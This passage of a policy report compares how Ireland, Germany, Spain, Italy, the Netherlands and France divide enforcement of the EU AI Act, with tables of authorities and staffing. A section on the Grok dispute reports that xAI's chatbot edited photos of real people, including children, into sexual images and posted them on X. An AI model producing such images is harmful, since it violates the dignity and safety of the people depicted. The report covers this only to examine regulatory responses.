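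The European Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, would have centralised more supervision. It would have made the Commission the only supervisor of most AI systems that run on their maker's own model, and would also have given it supervision of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Lynch and Davis do not mention this transfer among the key changes that negotiators agreed in May 2026, but their list is only a selection. The wider the transfer, the less supervision of the best-known AI products depends on Irish staffing and the more it depends on staffing at the EU AI Office.

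Online platforms have a further set of rules, the EU's Digital Services Act. It makes the Commission responsible for the systemic risks of very large platforms, with help from a coordinator in each state. Ireland's coordinator is Coimisiún na Meán. For a large technology company with its EU base in Dublin, responsibility therefore falls as follows:

| Rules | Lead authority | Role of other authorities |
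|---|---|---|
| GDPR | DPC | Other national regulators can object to its draft decision |
| Digital Services Act: systemic risks of very large platforms | European Commission | Coimisiún na Meán assists |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | EU AI Office | National authorities can ask it for information |
| AI Act: a system on its maker's own model | EU AI Office, under Article 75 | National authorities cooperate |
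| AI Act: other systems | Authority in any state where the system is on the market | Other states can object, and the Commission then decides |

### The Grok images

The dispute over Grok tested these rules. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on the social network X, whose EU company is in Dublin. Around the start of 2026, users had Grok edit photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses, and it posted many of the results publicly on X. OCO cited the spread of child sexual abuse material from Grok as a reason to prohibit such tools.

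The three authorities took different parts of the case:

- **The European Commission** opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it made Grok's features available in the EU.
- **Coimisiún na Meán** worked with the Commission before the investigation opened and became formally associated with it as the coordinator in X's home state. It did not lead the case, because X is a very large platform.
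- **The DPC** announced its own inquiry under the GDPR on 17 February. It covers whether X had a lawful basis for using people's personal data in this way, built in adequate protection and assessed the risks beforehand. The DPC already had an inquiry open from April 2025 into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

A week after the DPC's announcement, on 24 February, the parliamentary AI committee heard both Irish bodies on deepfakes.

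The authorities divided the work by law. The DPC could examine the use of a woman's photograph as personal data, while the Commission could examine X's wider failure to control the risk. X had to answer to two investigators about the same feature, which is the duplication business groups fear. But a single Irish AI regulator would not have prevented it, since neither investigation used the AI Act.

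The AI Act was little help at the time because it did not expressly ban tools that create sexual images of people without their consent, and the Irish Act was still a General Scheme. The Digital Omnibus has since added that ban, which now applies and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

If Grok produced such images now, the EU AI Office would be the natural authority to act under the AI Act, because xAI makes both the chatbot and the model. National authorities would matter more for a small "nudification" app that runs on another company's model. Any state where the app was available could start the Article 79 procedure, which has shorter deadlines for banned practices. In Ireland, a fine would be harder to obtain if the case fell to Coimisiún na Meán or the DPC, because the July commencement order left both out of the adjudication procedure.

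A victim could also struggle to get help directly from Coimisiún na Meán because, as OCO points out, the regulator's powers over individual complaints cover social media companies but not every AI company. Those powers are better suited to an image that someone posts on X than to one that an app generates and a classmate shares by private message. OCO wanted Irish legislation to ban the apps and give the regulator and the police a clear basis for working together on such cases.

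## How other member states divide the work

Spain has a dedicated AI agency, Germany has put its telecoms and energy regulator in charge, and Italy has chosen its cybersecurity agency. None of these bodies supervises all AI in its country, partly because the AI Act makes full centralisation difficult.

### Why no state is fully centralised

Article 74 of the AI Act limits how every member state, including Ireland, can divide the work. It steers oversight of regulated products and financial services towards their existing supervisors, and oversight of sensitive public uses such as policing towards the data protection authority or an equally independent body.

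For products and finance, a state can choose another authority if it ensures coordination with the usual one. In March 2026, Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, asked the federal government to do this for products and have one federal authority supervise them. It argued that the principle of "one authority, one product" was wrong for AI. The government refused, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). It said that nobody can assess the risk of an AI system separately from the machine or medical device that contains it, and that companies wanted to keep the supervisors they knew.

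States have more freedom in assigning the rest of the work, which includes recruitment, education and many of the banned practices. They can give it all to one default authority or divide it among several.

### From one main authority to many

Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped the authorities of the 27 member states and three neighbouring countries for the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre. He classed 20 of the 30 countries as "federated", including Ireland, France and Italy, and eight as "centralised", including Spain, Germany and the Netherlands. The other two had no settled structure.

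These labels are too simple. Germany's "centralised" system has separate supervisors for products, banks, the media and the public bodies of its sixteen states, while "federated" Italy has one main authority. The mapping lists only 41 market surveillance authorities across all 30 countries. Ireland alone has fifteen competent authorities, so the mapping probably omits many sectoral bodies.

A more useful question is which authority takes a case that no existing supervisor covers. The table starts with states that have a clear default authority and ends with those that divide the work most.

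| State | Default authority | Coordinator | Main exceptions | National law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | A centre inside the Bundesnetzagentur | Products, finance, media, state and local public bodies | In force since 29 July 2026 |
| Spain | AESIA | AESIA | Products, finance, borders, biometrics, courts | Bill before parliament in August 2026 |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | A committee in the prime minister's office | Finance | In force since October 2025 |
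| Netherlands | Data protection authority, as regulators advised in 2024 | Data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate | Products, finance, critical infrastructure | No contact point on the Commission's list in April 2026 |
| France | None in the 2025 plan, though the data protection authority has a large share | Consumer protection directorate | Most fields have their own authority | No contact point on the Commission's list in April 2026 |
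| Ireland | None | AI Office of Ireland | Fifteen authorities divide the work by field | Nearly all in operation since 31 July 2026 |

### Spain

Spain approved the statutes of AESIA, its AI supervision agency, in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. The agency's role in the enforcement system still depended on a bill that the government sent to parliament in 2026. The Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the lower house, referred the bill to its economy committee on 8 June and published a dossier on it in August.

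Spain's bill makes AESIA the market surveillance authority wherever it does not name another body. The data protection agency would supervise AI in border management and biometric identification, and the General Council of the Judiciary would supervise AI in the justice system. Existing product authorities would remain responsible for their products. Slides in *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), from the prime minister's office, list the Bank of Spain, the securities regulator and the insurance directorate as the authorities for finance, and describe AESIA as a referee.

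The Spanish government calls its market surveillance "decentralised" in the explanatory memorandum to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), although Spain is usually cited as an example of a centralised model. Much like the Irish government, it argues that supervisors need specialist knowledge because AI systems are so varied.

Spain's AESIA would also be an enforcer. It could temporarily take over a product authority's AI work, but only for regulated products and only if the authority reported that it lacked the means to do the work. Ireland's AI Office cannot take over a regulator's cases. AESIA could also lend technical help under an agreement.

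### Germany

Germany's law took effect two days before nearly all of Ireland's did. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Bundesnetzagentur, or Federal Network Agency, the market surveillance authority unless the law says otherwise. The agency, which already regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways, is also the single point of contact and the central office for complaints. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) calls the result a "hybrid approach".

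BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, covers AI that is directly connected with a regulated financial activity. If a bank used one AI system to assess borrowers and another to choose staff, BaFin would supervise the first and the Bundesnetzagentur the second, a division that Irish banks also face. The Bundesrat warned that this would leave banks continually asking which authority was responsible. The government answered that most cases would be clear and that the authorities could settle the others quickly.

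Like Ireland's AI Office, a coordination centre inside the Bundesnetzagentur gives other authorities expert help on request and works towards common answers to legal questions that affect several sectors. Unlike the AI Office, the centre belongs to an agency that handles its own cases. German law also requires it to involve civil society and trade unions regularly, while Ireland's forum has no provision for involving either group.

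The federal government published detailed staffing plans in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026):

| Body | Planned posts for the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 33.2 specialist and 9.8 support |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 |
| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector | 8 |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 |

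The federal government expected the system to cost about €49 million a year. States and municipalities would pay €33.1 million of that, about two-thirds, even though the system is supposedly centralised. The Bundesrat thought even this was too low, and said the estimate of €28,000 for the states' one-off costs was unrealistic.

Ireland's €1.4 million for its AI Office in 2026 is not obviously small per person compared with Germany's figures, which cover many authorities and a population about fifteen times as large. But a smaller population does not reduce the need for expertise proportionally, because an Irish regulator examining a recruitment tool needs much the same skills as a German one.

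#### Criticism within Germany

The sharpest dispute over the Bundesnetzagentur concerned AI in policing, migration, justice and elections. Data protection authorities wanted to supervise these systems themselves, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*. The law instead gives the federal part of this work to a chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of the agency's president and two vice-presidents.

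The Bundesrat doubted that this met the AI Act's independence rule and warned that the EU could take legal action against Germany. The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber would be completely independent. The law bars the chamber from taking instructions, and staff who work for it answer only to its members. But the federal digital ministry still supervises part of the Bundesnetzagentur, so the agency's leaders must refuse instructions in one role and may have to accept them in another. Ireland avoids this problem by giving the work to the DPC.

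The law also limits the Bundesnetzagentur's power over federal tax offices. If the agency suspects that one of them has broken the AI Act in administering taxes, it can use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree by a deadline the agency sets, the ministry takes over the case. Germany, like Ireland, therefore has the State supervise itself in some cases. In Ireland, the Health Service Executive is due to do this for some medical AI.

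Germany is also debating fragmentation. State authorities supervise AI used by state and local bodies, including most police forces. The Bundesrat feared that these authorities would interpret the AI Act differently, examine the same software several times and compete for scarce specialists. It wanted central supervision nationwide and suggested a treaty between the federal government and the states as one way to achieve it. The government agreed to consider a treaty, and the Bundesnetzagentur says that states may now delegate their supervision to it. States that do not delegate will still need their own experts.

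### Italy, the Netherlands and France

Italy legislated sooner than Germany or Ireland. Its Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, makes the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) the market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) the notifying authority. A committee in the prime minister's office coordinates the two agencies. The Bank of Italy, the securities regulator Consob and the insurance regulator IVASS supervise AI in finance. The law left the details of enforcement powers and penalties to later government decrees.

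Italy therefore has a main authority alongside others. ACN also answers to the prime minister, so ministers are closer to individual cases than in Ireland, where the AI Office does not investigate companies.

In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), and the digital infrastructure inspectorate, the RDI, advised the government that the AP should supervise most Annex III uses. Product supervisors would keep responsibility for their products, financial supervisors would cover finance, and the AP and RDI would jointly coordinate the system.

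Of the five foreign systems, the Dutch one is closest to what ICCL proposed for Ireland in the same year. One body could apply both the AI Act and data protection law to many of the same AI systems. This would show whether ICCL was right to want one body to enforce both laws, but the Netherlands had not put a contact point on the Commission's list by April 2026.

The French plan is closer to Ireland's. In September 2025 the government proposed that the DGCCRF, the consumer protection directorate of the economy ministry, should coordinate many authorities. The data protection authority, CNIL, would oversee a large share of the sensitive uses, the media regulator Arcom would take part, and the banking and insurance supervisor would cover finance. The government's digital regulation experts and the national cybersecurity agency would provide shared technical help. Parliament still had to approve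 the plan.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of designations up to July 2025, reports that France's decision took months, apparently because the government struggled to settle which powers each authority would get. Ireland settled this sooner, at least on paper.

### Ireland's early start

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, 13 had not announced theirs and 21 had not submitted a national implementing law, according to the same study. Ireland signed its first designations into law that week, and Matheson counted it among the first six states to designate authorities. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed contact points for only eight states, and three of those, including Spain's, were awaiting final adoption. It listed none for Germany, France or the Netherlands.

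The Irish government overstated its readiness in September 2025 when it said, as Euronews reported, that Ireland was among the few states fully ready to enforce the AI Act. Matheson pointed out that the new authorities might not be able to enforce anything without national legislation, which took another ten months. Germany designated its authorities almost a year after Ireland, but both countries gave their authorities their powers in the same week.

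Ireland's early start does not show that a distributed model is quicker, because France planned one and was late, while Italy chose a main authority and was early. Spain created its agency before any other member state but was still waiting for its law.

### Complaints, expertise and results

Both Ireland and Germany let people complain in one place. Germany's central office must forward a complaint that belongs to another authority and tell the complainant which authority has it. Ireland's AI Office has a similar duty, so making a complaint need not be harder in a distributed system. Germany has an advantage once the complaint is made, because the office that receives a complaint about a recruitment tool belongs to the agency that will normally investigate it. In Ireland, the AI Office still has to pass the complaint to the WRC.

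Germany also has a clearer advantage in concentrating expertise. The Bundesnetzagentur's specialists can learn from the agency's own investigations and draw on them when they advise other authorities, while the experts at Ireland's AI Office will depend on fifteen regulators to share their cases. This is a good reason to expect better technical support in Germany, but the German posts are only planned, and the agency may not have filled them all.

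There is little evidence on which system enforces the law better, because most high-risk duties do not apply yet and regulators have no body of cases in which to compare delays, fines or interpretations. According to Shadow AI Watch (2026), the European Parliament's researchers warned in March that the widespread use of decentralised models could lead to uneven enforcement. The German states' complaints suggest that enforcement could also be uneven in systems with a main authority.

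Even the structures are hard to compare quickly, and Lynch and Davis did not have time to compare them in detail for the Irish parliament. The first useful evidence on results may come from the bans on certain AI practices, which already apply in every member state. If a company sold software in both Germany and Ireland that infers workers' emotions, the Bundesnetzagentur could investigate it now, while the WRC would first need the powers it has been promised.
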